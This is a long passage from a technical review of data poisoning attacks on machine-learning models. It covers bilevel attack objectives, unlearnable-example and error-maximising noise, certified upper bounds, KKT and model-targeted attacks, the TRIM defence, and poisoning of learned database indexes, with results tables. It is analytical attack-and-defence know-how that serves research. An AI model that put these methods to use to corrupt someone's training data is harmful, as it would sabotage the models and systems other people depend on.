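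A better search wouldn't help an attacker who maximises clean training error either. If the poisoned response is t, the weights become (1, t) and the validation error is t², so an attacker who maximises W_val pushes t as far from zero as the limits allow. But the gradient of the clean training error is zero for every t, so gradient ascent on it never moves t from its starting value.

Only a weight penalty would reflect the change. Half the sum of the squared weights rises from 0.5 to 1. But a model that fits its data almost exactly must have a small λ, so the penalty adds little to W_tr. With λ = 0.01, the attack raises W_tr by about 0.005 and the validation error by 0.96. The penalty also doesn't depend on which weights matter for future predictions. If the second feature were zero in all future cases, the attack would do no harm, but the penalty would rise by the same amount.

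Clean training error does increase when poisoned points contradict the clean ones. If the attacker adds a point with features (1, 0) and response 0, no weights fit both it and the clean example. Training then sets the first weight to 0.5, and the clean error rises to 0.25.

### Validation loss against neural networks

Neural networks often have enough weights to fit every training point. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked one with more than 450,000 weights and only 1,000 clean training images. The usual classification loss never quite reaches zero, because it keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. An attack on a network might therefore change W_tr slightly, but the change could be tiny compared with the damage.

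Muñoz-González and colleagues maximised W_val instead and, according to Zhao and colleagues, were the first to use this approach on neural networks. They did not compare it with W_tr, so the case against W_tr here rests on the argument above.

The effect of retraining is also harder to calculate for networks, because their training rarely reaches the exact minimum that the gradient for convex models assumes. The 2017 method instead simulates a limited number of training steps, then traces them backwards. Reversing the steps recovers the earlier weights, so the attacker doesn't have to store them all.

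The method worked on small models. Adding up to 20 poisoned points to 100 emails raised the error of two linear spam filters to as much as 30%, and that of a network with 10 hidden units to as much as 25%. On ransomware, the small network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

The network with 450,000 weights was trained to tell apart handwritten 1s, 5s and 6s. Adding 10 poisoned images to the 1,000 clean ones raised its error only slightly, while the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3% in the same test. Muñoz-González and colleagues described the experiment as a proof of concept and left a fuller evaluation of deep networks to later work.

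*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) applies the same objective to much larger training sets. Its method estimates the effect of retraining from the curvature of the training loss, as the convex formula does, but at the network's current weights instead of an exact minimum. The attack alternates between improving the poisoned points and training the simulated model further. A separate network generates all the poisoned images together from real ones, without changing their labels.

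They tested it on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker could add three points for every 100 clean examples, a poisoning rate of 2.9%. The last three columns give the fall in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Flipped labels | 2017 method | Method of Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
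| Digits | Logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| Digits | Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| Digits | Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Photographs | Convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | Not run | 4.29 |
| Photographs | ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | Not run | 5.54 |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across a whole image, and ResNet-18 is a standard one with 18 layers. Lu and colleagues did not run the 2017 method on the photographs because it was too slow. On the digits, it took 2,153 hours to attack the convolutional network, while their own method took 75.

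They conclude that networks are generally more robust than logistic regression. The networks' accuracy did fall less, but they also made fewer mistakes to begin with. On the digits, the attack raised logistic regression's error from 7.65% to 10.44%, an increase of about a third, and more than doubled the convolutional network's error, from 0.87% to 1.98%. ResNet-18's error also doubled, from about 5% to 10.6%.

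Lu and colleagues found that two older attacks weakened as the training set grew, with the budget fixed at 3%. The 2017 spam results came from training on 100 emails, so they probably overstate what the same method would do to a filter trained on thousands.

The attack depends heavily on simulating the retraining. In another test, the attacker never updated the simulated model, and the three-layer network's accuracy fell by only 0.02 points instead of 1.50. Evidently, an attacker can learn little from a fixed clean model about how the defender's model will respond to a few added points.

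### Closer estimates of retraining

Recent work has made attacks on W_val stronger without changing the objective. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* keeps the problem and the 3% budget used by Lu and colleagues, but estimates the curvature separately for each layer of the network, so inverting it takes little compute. The falls in accuracy, again in percentage points, are averages over five runs.

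| Data | Model | Earlier curvature estimate | Layer-by-layer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 2.78 | 5.40 |
| Digits | Small network | 1.48 | 3.99 |
| Photographs | Convolutional network | 2.04 | 3.44 |

The new attacks also ran faster, taking 6.2 hours on the photographs instead of 21.5. All three reduced accuracy by more than the attacker's 3% budget, the threshold Suya and colleagues use for an effective attack.

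The photograph result is weaker than it looks, because Lu and colleagues reported a fall of 4.29 points in their own test of the earlier method on a convolutional network, which is larger than either figure in the last row. The two papers' networks had different clean accuracies (69.44% and 64.30%), so the tests don't show which attack would do more harm to the same model. The comparison within the newer paper is more informative because it changes the curvature estimate and keeps the defender's model the same.

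Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, calculate gradients through the training process at large scale. They also adjust training so that its outcome responds more smoothly to small changes, which makes those gradients more useful. They report that their method outperformed earlier attacks on overall accuracy by an order of magnitude. The modest damage in older experiments therefore partly reflects poor estimates of retraining, and doesn't establish a limit on what attacks on networks can do.

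### Changing all the training data

An attacker who can alter most or all of the training data has other options. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to let people post photographs online without making them useful for training other people's models. Here the "attacker" is the owner of the photographs, and the "defender" is someone who trains on them without permission.

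Their objective is to minimise the training loss in two ways at once. The model's parameters θ minimise it as usual, and so does a small change δ to each image x with label y:

min over θ of the average of [min over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Error-minimising noise changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range, which people generally don't notice. If the noise alone pushes the loss close to zero, training has little error left to correct, and the model learns little from the picture itself.

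A ResNet-18 trained on photographs altered this way classified 19.93% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with about 95% after training on clean data. Random guessing would get 10%. Giving every image in a class the same change reduced accuracy slightly further, to 16.42%.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the opposite and made the training loss as high as possible. Because they regard the full bilevel problem as intractable for neural networks, they train one model on clean data, fix its parameters at θ*, and look for changes that raise its loss:

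max over δ of the average of L(f_θ*(x + δ), y)

The defender then trains a new model on the altered images with their original labels. With the same limit on the changes, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, below chance. In the same comparison, error-minimising noise reduced accuracy to 19.85%, and random noise left it at 90.52%.

Huang and colleagues had also tried error-maximising changes designed separately for each image, and concluded that these could not stop a network from learning. They used 20 search steps per image, while Fowl and colleagues used 250, which may partly explain why their results differed. Fowl and colleagues' result seems to be reproducible, since *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) remade the altered images with the public code and got a test accuracy of 8.2%.

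### How opposite objectives can both do harm

A small example shows how raising and lowering the training loss can both damage a model. Suppose images of class +1 have features (1, 1) and images of class −1 have features (−1, −1). The first feature represents content that small changes to an image can't affect, and the second represents faint patterns spread over many pixels, which small changes can shift by up to 3. The model computes a weighted sum of the features, called the score, and predicts the class from its sign. As before, training picks the smallest weights that fit the data, which here means giving class +1 a score of exactly 1 and class −1 a score of exactly −1.

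The attacker starts from the clean model and uses the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the score moves further in the correct direction. The table shows the changes to class +1, and the changes to class −1 are their mirror image.

| Effect on the clean model's loss | Altered features | Clean model's score on the altered image | Weights after retraining | New model's score on the original image |
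|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (1, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Lower | (1, 4) | 2.5 | (0.06, 0.24) | 0.29 |
| Higher | (1, −2) | −0.5 | (0.2, −0.4) | −0.2 |

After the change that lowers the loss, the new model relies four times as heavily on the second feature as on the first. It still classifies the original image correctly, but by a smaller margin. It would misclassify a new image of class +1 with features (1, −0.5), which the clean model gets right.

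The change that raises the loss gives the second feature a negative weight, so the new model gets even the original image wrong. In both cases, the new model gives the altered images a score of exactly 1, so the defender can't detect the problem from the training loss.

The two objectives have opposite signs because they describe the loss of the model the attacker used to design the changes. The harm comes from another model, which trains on the altered data later. (The example uses a fixed clean model for both changes, whereas Huang and colleagues update theirs as they go.)

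Fowl and colleagues found evidence for this explanation of their attack. The attack might, for example, add cat features to a photograph of a dog and keep the label "dog". A new model trained on such images learns to associate those features with dogs, and then mistakes real cats for dogs. When the researchers made every image of a class resemble one chosen wrong class, the new models confused the same pairs of classes. When they relabelled the altered images with the classes the original model predicted for them, ResNet-18's test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, because the images still contained useful information that had been under the wrong labels.

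The title finding of *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* fits the same account. A pattern the model learns quickly can reduce the training loss before the model has learned much from the rest of the image.

Clean training error works again as a measure of damage when the defender trains only on the altered images, because the originals are then as new to the model as a validation set would be. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of the altered training images but only 6.16% of the originals, almost the same as its 6.25% on separate images. The owner of the originals could therefore measure the damage without collecting more data. Clean training error failed in the earlier two-weight example because the defender had trained on the clean point.

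### Why a few clean examples make such a difference

Suppose the defender in the two-class example also has one unaltered image, with features (1, 1). A model that fits both this image and the altered one must have weights (1, 0), whichever change the attacker made. It ignores the second feature, so the attack does no harm.

One image doesn't rescue a real network as easily, but the pattern is similar. Huang and colleagues altered different shares of CIFAR-10 and also trained ResNet-18 on only the clean images.

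| Share of images altered | Accuracy with altered and clean images | Accuracy with the clean images alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | No clean images |

Altering the first 80% of the images lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and altering the last 20% lowered it by another 67. With every mixture of clean and altered images, the model did slightly better than one trained on the clean images alone. The altered images added little to what the model learned from the clean ones and didn't undo it.

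Error-maximising changes gave similar results. When 20% of the images were clean, Fowl and colleagues measured 88.23% accuracy after training on the mixture and 87.90% after training on the clean images alone. When half were clean, training on the mixture gave slightly lower accuracy, at 92.20% against 92.48%.

An attacker who can only insert points can't remove the defender's clean data, so even if the attacker doubles the size of the training set, half of it is still clean. Lu and colleagues tried this with flipped labels on the digits, and accuracy fell by only about 0.1 points for both the three-layer and the convolutional network.

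Inserting error-minimising images with the usual 3% budget reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.19 points, compared with 5.54 for the attack on W_val. Error-minimising noise gives the model a pattern that predicts the label, but a model with plenty of clean images still has to learn the real content. An inserted point has to change how the model treats clean images, so it helps to maximise the loss on those images.

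When an attacker alters every image, the simpler objective can work better. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* compared error-minimising noise with four methods for solving the full bilevel problem. The best bilevel method took 3.8 hours and reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.36% to 42.33%, while error-minimising noise reduced it to 32.71% in under half an hour. As with linear regression, how well the attacker optimises an objective can matter more than which objective they choose.

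"All the data" can also mean all the examples of one class. Huang and colleagues altered only the bird photographs in CIFAR-10, and the resulting model misclassified birds but learned the other classes almost normally. They then altered the training photographs of 50 people in a face dataset with more than 10,000 others. The trained model recognised those 50 people in clean photographs 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time.

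The protection was weaker when the task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Altering one person's photographs can stop a model from learning that person's name, but this model had still learned from everyone else's photographs how to compare faces, and it could apply that skill to the 50 people.

### Training in other ways

The largest effects above come from networks that start with random weights and train normally on the altered images. Adversarial training is one way to weaken these effects. At each step, the defender changes the images slightly to raise the model's current loss, then trains on the changed images. The model learns to ignore small changes, including many of the attacker's.

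This restored accuracy to 79% in Huang and colleagues' experiments and to 83.01% in Fowl and colleagues'. Other defences that Fowl and colleagues tried were much less effective. Accuracy was 11.94% with blurred images and 15.86% when pairs of images and their labels were mixed.

Adversarial training takes more computation and usually makes a model less accurate on clean data. Fowl and colleagues mention an ImageNet model whose accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training, without any poisoning. A defender who suspects that some of the data has been altered would have to weigh that drop in accuracy against the damage from the attack.

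*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) changes the attacker's objective to anticipate adversarial training, which can raise the training loss that error-minimising noise lowers. Its noise therefore minimises the loss after the defender has made the small changes that raise it most. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its altered images reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% below training on the originals. It also notes that owners can't revise their images after releasing them, so the changes have to withstand training methods that others may adopt later.

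Pretraining is a more ordinary obstacle, because many developers start from a network already trained on a large collection of images. In *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 61.82% accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise, against 84.10% after training on clean images. For VGG-11, the figures were 80.90% and 88.39%. The pretrained networks could already recognise useful content, so they didn't depend on the added patterns. Accuracy on clean test images fell steadily as Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with randomly initialised ones.

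They then used a bilevel problem to design changes that target a pretrained model. The inner level trains the model to give altered images their correct labels. The outer level chooses changes that pull the model towards designated wrong labels, whatever the image shows. These changes reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%, so pretraining doesn't protect a defender from every attack of this kind.

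Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested a defender who freezes some pretrained layers and trains only the others. With error-minimising noise, ResNet-18 reached 18.47% accuracy when trained from scratch and between 42% and 65% depending on which layers were frozen. The early layers mattered most. With another type of noise, freezing the first two of the network's four blocks gave 79.27% accuracy, while freezing the last two gave 12.41%. They suggest that the early layers have learned the structure of natural images and filter out patterns that don't fit it.

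An owner can design changes to images for a particular set of pretrained weights, but Wang and colleagues found that such changes protected the images less well against models with other weights. They propose changes that the early layers process more like natural image content, and report that these work better than existing methods across several ways of training.

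## Why do some attacks and guarantees count the poisoned points in the loss?

Counting the poisoned points lets researchers calculate an upper limit on the damage that any attack could do. An attack found by gradient ascent gives only a lower limit, because the search may have stopped before finding a more damaging one. The upper limit can be calculated because the defender already minimises the loss on the contaminated training data, and the problem is much easier to solve when the attacker maximises that same loss.

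This number includes the model's errors on the poisoned points, which is a drawback because those errors harm nobody in most applications. A later section covers systems in which they do cause harm.

### From test loss to contaminated loss

Steinhardt and colleagues consider a defender who first filters out suspicious examples and then trains on the rest, with a cap on the size of the weights. Their argument has three steps:

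1. With enough clean data, a model's expected loss on fresh examples is close to its average loss on the clean training data.
2. No example has a negative loss. Adding the poisoned points' losses to the sum, while still dividing by n, can therefore only raise the result, so the clean training loss is at most the contaminated-training objective.
3. The defender chooses the model that minimises the contaminated-training objective. The worst test loss is therefore at most about

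M = max over D_p of [min over θ of (1/n) Σ loss(θ)]

The sum runs over the clean training data and the poisoned points, and the attacker may use only points that pass the filter.

With W_tr, by contrast, the attacker maximises only the clean part of the sum, while the defender minimises the whole sum. A change that helps one side doesn't necessarily hurt the other, so the problem remains bilevel.

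### Turning the game into a limit

M still requires a search over every possible set of p poisoned points. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this by reversing the order of play, so that the defender picks a model first and the attacker responds. Moving second can only help the attacker, so the reversed game gives a value at least as high as M. It is also simpler, because the attacker's best response to a fixed model is to put all p points wherever the model's loss is highest. The defender then has to minimise

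U(θ) = (average clean loss) + (p/n) × (highest loss on any point that passes the filter)

U(θ) is an upper limit on M for every θ, so a poor search over θ only makes the limit higher than necessary. If we instead search for an attack and miss the strongest one, the model looks safer than it is.

In the running example, with no regularisation and one added response between 0 and 1,

U(w) = 0.0325 + (w − 0.45)² + ¼ max(w², (1 − w)²)

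At the clean fit, w = 0.45, this gives a limit of 0.108. The lowest limit is 0.0975, at w = 0.5.

Steinhardt and colleagues minimise U with an algorithm that also produces an attack. At each step, it finds the worst permitted point for the current model, then moves the model slightly in the direction that lowers U. After p steps, the points it has found form a candidate attack.

If the loss is convex, they prove that the gap between the limit and the contaminated loss from this attack is no larger than the algorithm's average regret. Regret is the extra loss the sequence of models incurs over the best single model chosen in hindsight. Its average shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, so with many poisoned points the attack nearly reaches the limit. But the proof covers only the contaminated loss, and the attack may raise the loss on clean data by much less.

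### How loose the limit can be

Suppose the attacker in the running example adds a response of 1, which moves w to 0.56. The clean training loss is then 0.0446. The poisoned point has a squared error of 0.1936, and adding a quarter of this to the clean loss gives a contaminated-training objective of 0.093. The attack has raised the clean loss by 0.0121 and the contaminated-training objective by 0.0605, five times as much.

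The contaminated-training objective can also favour the weaker attack. Suppose the defender has ten copies of each clean response, 40 in all, and the attacker may add ten.

| Responses added | Fitted w | Clean training loss | Contaminated-training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 1s | 0.56 | 0.0446 | 0.0930 |
| Seven 1s and three 0s | 0.50 | 0.0350 | 0.0975 |

The mixture reaches the upper limit exactly, but raises the clean loss by only about a fifth as much as ten 1s do. No prediction can fit both 0 and 1, so the mixed points keep the training loss high while partly cancelling each other's effect on the model. The algorithm described above would approach this mixture, because the worst response is 1 when w is below 0.5 and 0 when w is above 0.5, so w settles around 0.5.

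Linear regression has a similar problem even with a single poisoned point. As before, e is the gap between the poisoned response and the clean model's prediction, and h is the point's leverage (how unusual its features are). Without regularisation, the point raises the contaminated-training objective by

(1/n) e² / (1 + h)

The rise in clean loss, given earlier, is (1/n) e²h / (1 + h)². The contaminated rise is larger by a factor of 1 + 1/h, so the limit is loosest for points with ordinary features. With 100 clean examples and a gap of 0.5, the two scores compare as follows:

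| Features of the poisoned point | Leverage | Rise in contaminated loss | Rise in clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| Very unusual | 1 | 0.00125 | 0.000625 |

The unusual point does about 25 times as much damage but has only half the contaminated score. A point with average features contradicts many clean examples, so the model fits it badly and hardly changes.

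Steinhardt and colleagues note that the second step of their argument is nearly tight if the model fits the poisoned points well, because those points then add almost nothing to the contaminated loss.

### What the limit assumes

The first step needs the clean training loss to be close to the test loss for every model the defender might end up with, because the attacker can influence which one it is. For the hinge loss and similar losses, Steinhardt and colleagues use a standard result that bounds the difference, for all permitted models at once, by

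ρR (√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)))

Here ρ is the cap on the size of the weights, R is the largest size of any example's features, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 10,000 examples, ρR = 1 and δ = 5%, the difference is at most 0.032. If ρR is 10, the bound rises to 0.32, which is too loose to be useful for a model with a loss of 0.1.

The two-weight example in the previous section, where clean training error showed none of the damage, violates this assumption, but the inequality in the second step still holds for it.

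The argument also assumes that the defender trains on all the clean examples, although a real filter removes some of them. The filter must therefore keep any clean examples that matter to the fit. In one illustration, Steinhardt and colleagues set the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so the clean examples beyond them would have to matter little. If those examples included most of a rare kind of spam, removing them could raise the test error even without poisoning, and the limit would not account for this.

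The limit also holds only if the defender finds the lowest possible training loss. This is realistic for convex losses, but training a neural network might end at a bad local minimum, and an attacker might try to make that happen. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their algorithm could still generate attacks on such models, but that the upper limit would no longer be valid.

Finally, computing the limit requires clean data, which a defender facing a real attack may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to assess defences at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean.

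### How the limit performed

They tested linear SVMs on images and text. The first filter was idealised and used the true average of each class, rejecting points too far from it. The second estimated those averages from the contaminated training set. The table gives the amount of poison as a share of the clean data, so 30% corresponds to a poisoning rate of 23%.

| Task | Clean examples | Class averages used by the filter | Poison added | Test error |
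|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | True | 30% | At most 4% |
| Dog or fish | 1,800 | True | 30% | At most 4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | True | 3% | 12% → 23% |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | Estimated | 30% | 1% → 40% |
| Dog or fish | 1,800 | Estimated | 30% | 1% → 22% |

The 4% figures are the highest errors from the attacks they tried. The upper limits for any attack were 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish. An upper limit on the hinge loss is also an upper limit on the error rate, because every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1.

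On these image tasks, the clean loss was much closer to its upper limit than in the running example. Except with very small amounts of poison, the SVM fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so the clean loss nearly matched the limit. The models had hundreds or thousands of weights, which made it easier to fit the permitted points without losing much accuracy elsewhere.

The limit was much looser for text. Word counts have to be whole numbers. Steinhardt and colleagues ignored this when calculating the limit, to save time, but the attack had to respect it and used approximate methods to find valid points. The wide gap between the attack and the limit doesn't show whether the attack was weak or the limit too pessimistic. But the rise on the film reviews shows that a filter can fail even when it uses the true class averages. They attribute this to the large number of irrelevant words,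 which let the attacker alter the poisoned points without making them look unusual.

They also compared their attack with gradient ascent on the test loss. Their attack raised the test loss more, even though it maximised a different objective, and they suspect that gradient ascent got stuck in local optima. If so, their attack's better search more than made up for its indirect objective.

The guarantee needs a fixed filter, as the results with estimated averages show. When the averages are estimated, the attacker can shift them and so change which points the filter accepts. The best attack may then need several different kinds of points, and the proof that the attack reaches the limit no longer applies.

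### Three attacks on filtered data

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang compared three ways of handling the bilevel problem in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. All three choose points that satisfy constraints meant to get them past a filter, but they use different scores:

- **Influence attack:** follows the gradient of the test loss, using the implicit gradient described earlier.
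- **KKT attack:** first chooses a set of "decoy" weights that would do harm, then looks for poisoned points that would lead the defender to learn them. (KKT refers to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the minimum of the training loss.)
- **Min-max attack:** maximises the contaminated-training objective, as in the 2017 paper.

The influence attack has the most direct score but takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to keep retraining the model. The KKT attack fixes the weights in advance, which removes the nested training problem. The min-max attack updates the model as it adds points.

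With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. They worked against a range of common filters that stopped older attacks designed without filters in mind. The 29% error on film reviews is higher than the 23% reported in 2017, but the filters were different, so the increase doesn't measure how much a better score helps.

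The min-max attack is less effective when it chooses points the model cannot fit, as in the mixture of 0s and 1s. To discourage this, Koh and colleagues require the poisoned points to have a low loss under a decoy model. This ensures that some model fits the points well, so the attack has less to gain from raising the loss on those points alone. However, the attacker must now choose target weights, which the original attack did not require.

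They also simplify the search by proving that, for binary classifiers with losses such as the hinge loss, an attacker who can reach a model with many different poisoned points can reach the same model with copies of just two, one in each class. The proof allows fractional copies, so, as *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* points out, it doesn't justify using only two positions when the attacker must add a fixed whole number of points to each class.

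### Aiming at a chosen model

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, separate the choice of a harmful target model from the search for points that produce it. Their attack starts with the clean model and repeatedly adds the point on which the current model's loss exceeds the target's by the most. Becoming more like the target would therefore reduce the defender's loss most on that point. The attacker retrains the model after each addition and stops when it is close enough to the target.

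They measure closeness by the largest amount by which the current model's loss exceeds the target's on any possible example. With a convex loss and suitable regularisation, they prove that this distance shrinks towards zero as the attacker adds points. Leaving out the regularisation term, it is at most

(regret + target's total clean loss − clean model's total clean loss) / (γT)

after T points, where γ is a positive constant that depends on the target and the task. A target with a high clean training loss therefore tends to need more poison. In an attack on W_tr, a high clean training loss is the attacker's goal. Here it makes the goal harder to reach.

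The paper also gives a lower bound on the number of poisoned points. To reach the target, the poison must make it at least as attractive to the defender as any other model. Without regularisation, the attacker therefore needs at least

(target's total clean loss − other model's total clean loss) / (largest excess of the other model's loss over the target's on any one point)

Suppose the defender has the 40 clean responses from earlier and the attacker wants w = 0.6. Comparing this target with the clean fit of 0.45 gives a numerator of 0.9. The loss on a poisoned response of 1 is lower at the target than at the clean fit by at most 0.1425, so the attacker needs at least seven points. Comparing the target with w = 0.59 instead raises the minimum to 15, and adding fifteen responses of 1 moves the fit to exactly 0.6. A model near the target can therefore give a much stronger bound than the clean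 fit.

In experiments without filters, Suya and colleagues compared their method with the KKT attack using the same targets. These are some of the results after the largest number of added points they tested for each target:

| Task | Model | Clean accuracy | Target's accuracy | Points added | Accuracy after KKT attack | Accuracy after new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | SVM | 98.9% | 88.8% | 5,458 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
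| Dog or fish | SVM | 98.5% | 67.2% | 169 | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | Logistic regression | 99.1% | 89.0% | 2,113 | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| Dog or fish | Logistic regression | 98.5% | 67.3% | 181 | 99.5% | 72.5% |

The two attacks did about equally well on SVMs, but the KKT attack largely failed on logistic regression, where its optimisation problem is much harder. The lower bounds for the models that the new attack produced were 3,850 points for the digit SVM and 83 for the dog-and-fish SVM. A more efficient attack might therefore exist, especially for the dog-and-fish SVM.

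These experiments test how well an attack reaches a target, not whether the target was a good choice. Suya and colleagues chose targets using Koh and colleagues' method and left the search for better targets to future work. In that search, the attacker again has to choose an objective, because they need some measure of damage to rank candidate models, while also considering how many poisoned points each would require.

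Ranking targets by W_tr would combine these two considerations badly, because clean training loss also affects how hard a target is to reach. W_tr is also the same for targets that fit the clean training data equally well but do different amounts of harm on new data, as in the earlier regression example with two weights. The convergence proof doesn't show which target to choose, because it concerns reaching a given target with a growing number of points, not doing the most damage with a fixed number.

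### The TRIM guarantee

Defenders can also use the fact that losses are non-negative. TRIM, a defence for linear regression designed by Jagielski and colleagues, looks for the n examples in the contaminated training set that a model can fit best. It starts by fitting a model to n random examples. It then picks the n examples with the smallest errors under that model, refits, and repeats until the loss stops changing. The defender needs to know or estimate how many poisoned points there are.

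Their guarantee applies to the best possible choice of subset and model. If p is less than n, there are at least n − p clean training examples on which this model's mean squared error is at most

L* / (1 − p/n)

where L* is the clean model's training loss, including any regularisation term. The reasoning is short. The clean training data is itself a set of n examples, so the best subset can't have a loss above L*. At most p of the kept examples are poisoned, and leaving out their errors and the penalty can't increase the total. The squared errors on the remaining clean examples therefore add up to at most nL*, and dividing by n − p gives the bound.

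Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with p/n = 20%, where the limit is 1.25 times L*. At a poisoning rate of 20% as defined here, p/n is 25%, so the limit is about 1.33 times L*.

The guarantee doesn't cover clean examples that TRIM discards. Suppose the attacker in the running example adds a response of 0.8 and TRIM keeps four of the five.

| Responses kept | Fitted w | Loss on the kept responses | Loss on all four clean responses |
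|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.0325 | 0.0325 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.0250 | 0.0550 |

The second set has the lower loss, so the best solution by TRIM's criterion keeps the poisoned response and discards the genuine 0.2. The guarantee still holds because the mean squared error on the three clean responses it kept is 0.02, below the limit of 0.0433. But the loss on all four clean responses is 0.055, compared with 0.0374 if the defender had trained on everything. Ten copies of each response would give the same result, so more data doesn't help unless the poisoning rate falls.

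A guarantee about test error would need several further steps. First, the algorithm would have to find the best subset, but Jagielski and colleagues prove only that it stops after a finite number of iterations, possibly at a local minimum. In the example, stopping at the local minimum would help, because that is the clean set. Second, the error on the kept clean examples would have to be close to the error on all the clean examples. Jagielski and colleagues argue informally that this holds when p/n is small enough, but the kept examples are not a random sample, since TRIM selects those with small errors. Third, the clean training error would have to be close to the error on fresh examples, which is the first assumption in Steinhardt and colleagues' argument.

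TRIM did much better in experiments than its guarantee requires. For ridge regression and LASSO, its test error was no more than 1% above the unpoisoned model's on all three datasets. The same attacks raised the error of undefended ridge regression on house prices by a factor of about 60. For LASSO on house prices, TRIM's error was 6.4% lower than the unpoisoned model's, perhaps because it also discarded some unusual clean records. But Jagielski and colleagues chose these attacks because they did the most damage to undefended models, so the tests don't show how well TRIM would work against an attacker who planned for it.

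## When is a higher training loss itself the harm?

A higher training loss is itself the harm when people use the model on the examples it learned from. In the tasks described so far, an error on a training example harms nobody, because the defender already has the correct response. Training loss mattered only as a guide to errors on new inputs. But in a learned index, the training examples are the records that users look up.

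### A model that finds its own training data

A database can keep its records sorted by a key, such as a customer number, and use an index to find a record without reading the whole list. A learned index uses a model to predict a record's position from its key, then searches around that position. The further off the prediction is, the longer the search takes.

Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020), in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*, carried out the first study of poisoning attacks on these indexes. The simplest model they attack is a straight line. If the sorted keys are x₁ < x₂ < … < x_m, the key xᵢ has position i, also called its rank, and the defender chooses w and b to minimise

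(1/m) Σ (w xᵢ + b − i)²

The attacker inserts up to p keys before training to make this minimum, computed over the original and inserted keys together, as high as possible. This is the contaminated-training objective, except that it divides by n + p instead of n. The previous section used that objective to bound the loss on new data, but here it directly measures how badly the index predicts positions.

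Kornaropoulos and colleagues explain that there is no regularisation term because regularisation helps a model with unseen data, whereas most queries to an index are for stored keys. A validation set of other keys would be useless for measuring those lookups, because a key outside the index has no record to find.

The attacker also has less freedom than in ordinary regression, because they choose only the key. Its position depends on the other keys, and inserting it moves every larger key up by one.

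### What one inserted key does

*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) gives an example with the seven keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The attacker must insert unused whole numbers between the smallest and largest keys, because keys outside that range would be easy to spot. The most damaging single key to insert is 12.

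| Key | Position before | Predicted before | Position after | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.03 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 11 | 2 | 2.39 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 12 (inserted) | – | – | 3 | 3.00 |
| 13 | 3 | 2.69 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 19 | 4 | 3.59 | 5 | 4.24 |
| 32 | 5 | 5.55 | 6 | 6.52 |
| 36 | 6 | 6.15 | 7 | 7.23 |
| 39 | 7 | 6.60 | 8 | 7.76 |

The mean squared error rises from 0.128 to 0.298. The positions now climb steeply from 11 to 13 and slowly from 19 to 32, so no single line can fit both ranges.

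The model predicts the inserted key's position almost perfectly, so nearly all of the error falls on the seven original keys. The average error over those seven keys is 0.341, so including the inserted key makes the damage look slightly smaller. This average has to use the new positions because the records have moved.

### How much the error rose in experiments

Kornaropoulos and colleagues gave the attacker all the original keys and built the attack greedily, adding whichever key raised the error most and then repeating the search. They attacked single linear models and a two-stage index, in which a neural network sends each query to one of many linear models, each responsible for a block of consecutive keys. In the two-stage index, they targeted only the linear models and assumed the network always picked the right one.

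The table gives the largest increases they report, as multiples of the error without poisoning.

| Keys | Model | Whole model | Worst single line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, evenly spread | One line | 100× | – |
| Synthetic, normal distribution | One line | 8× | – |
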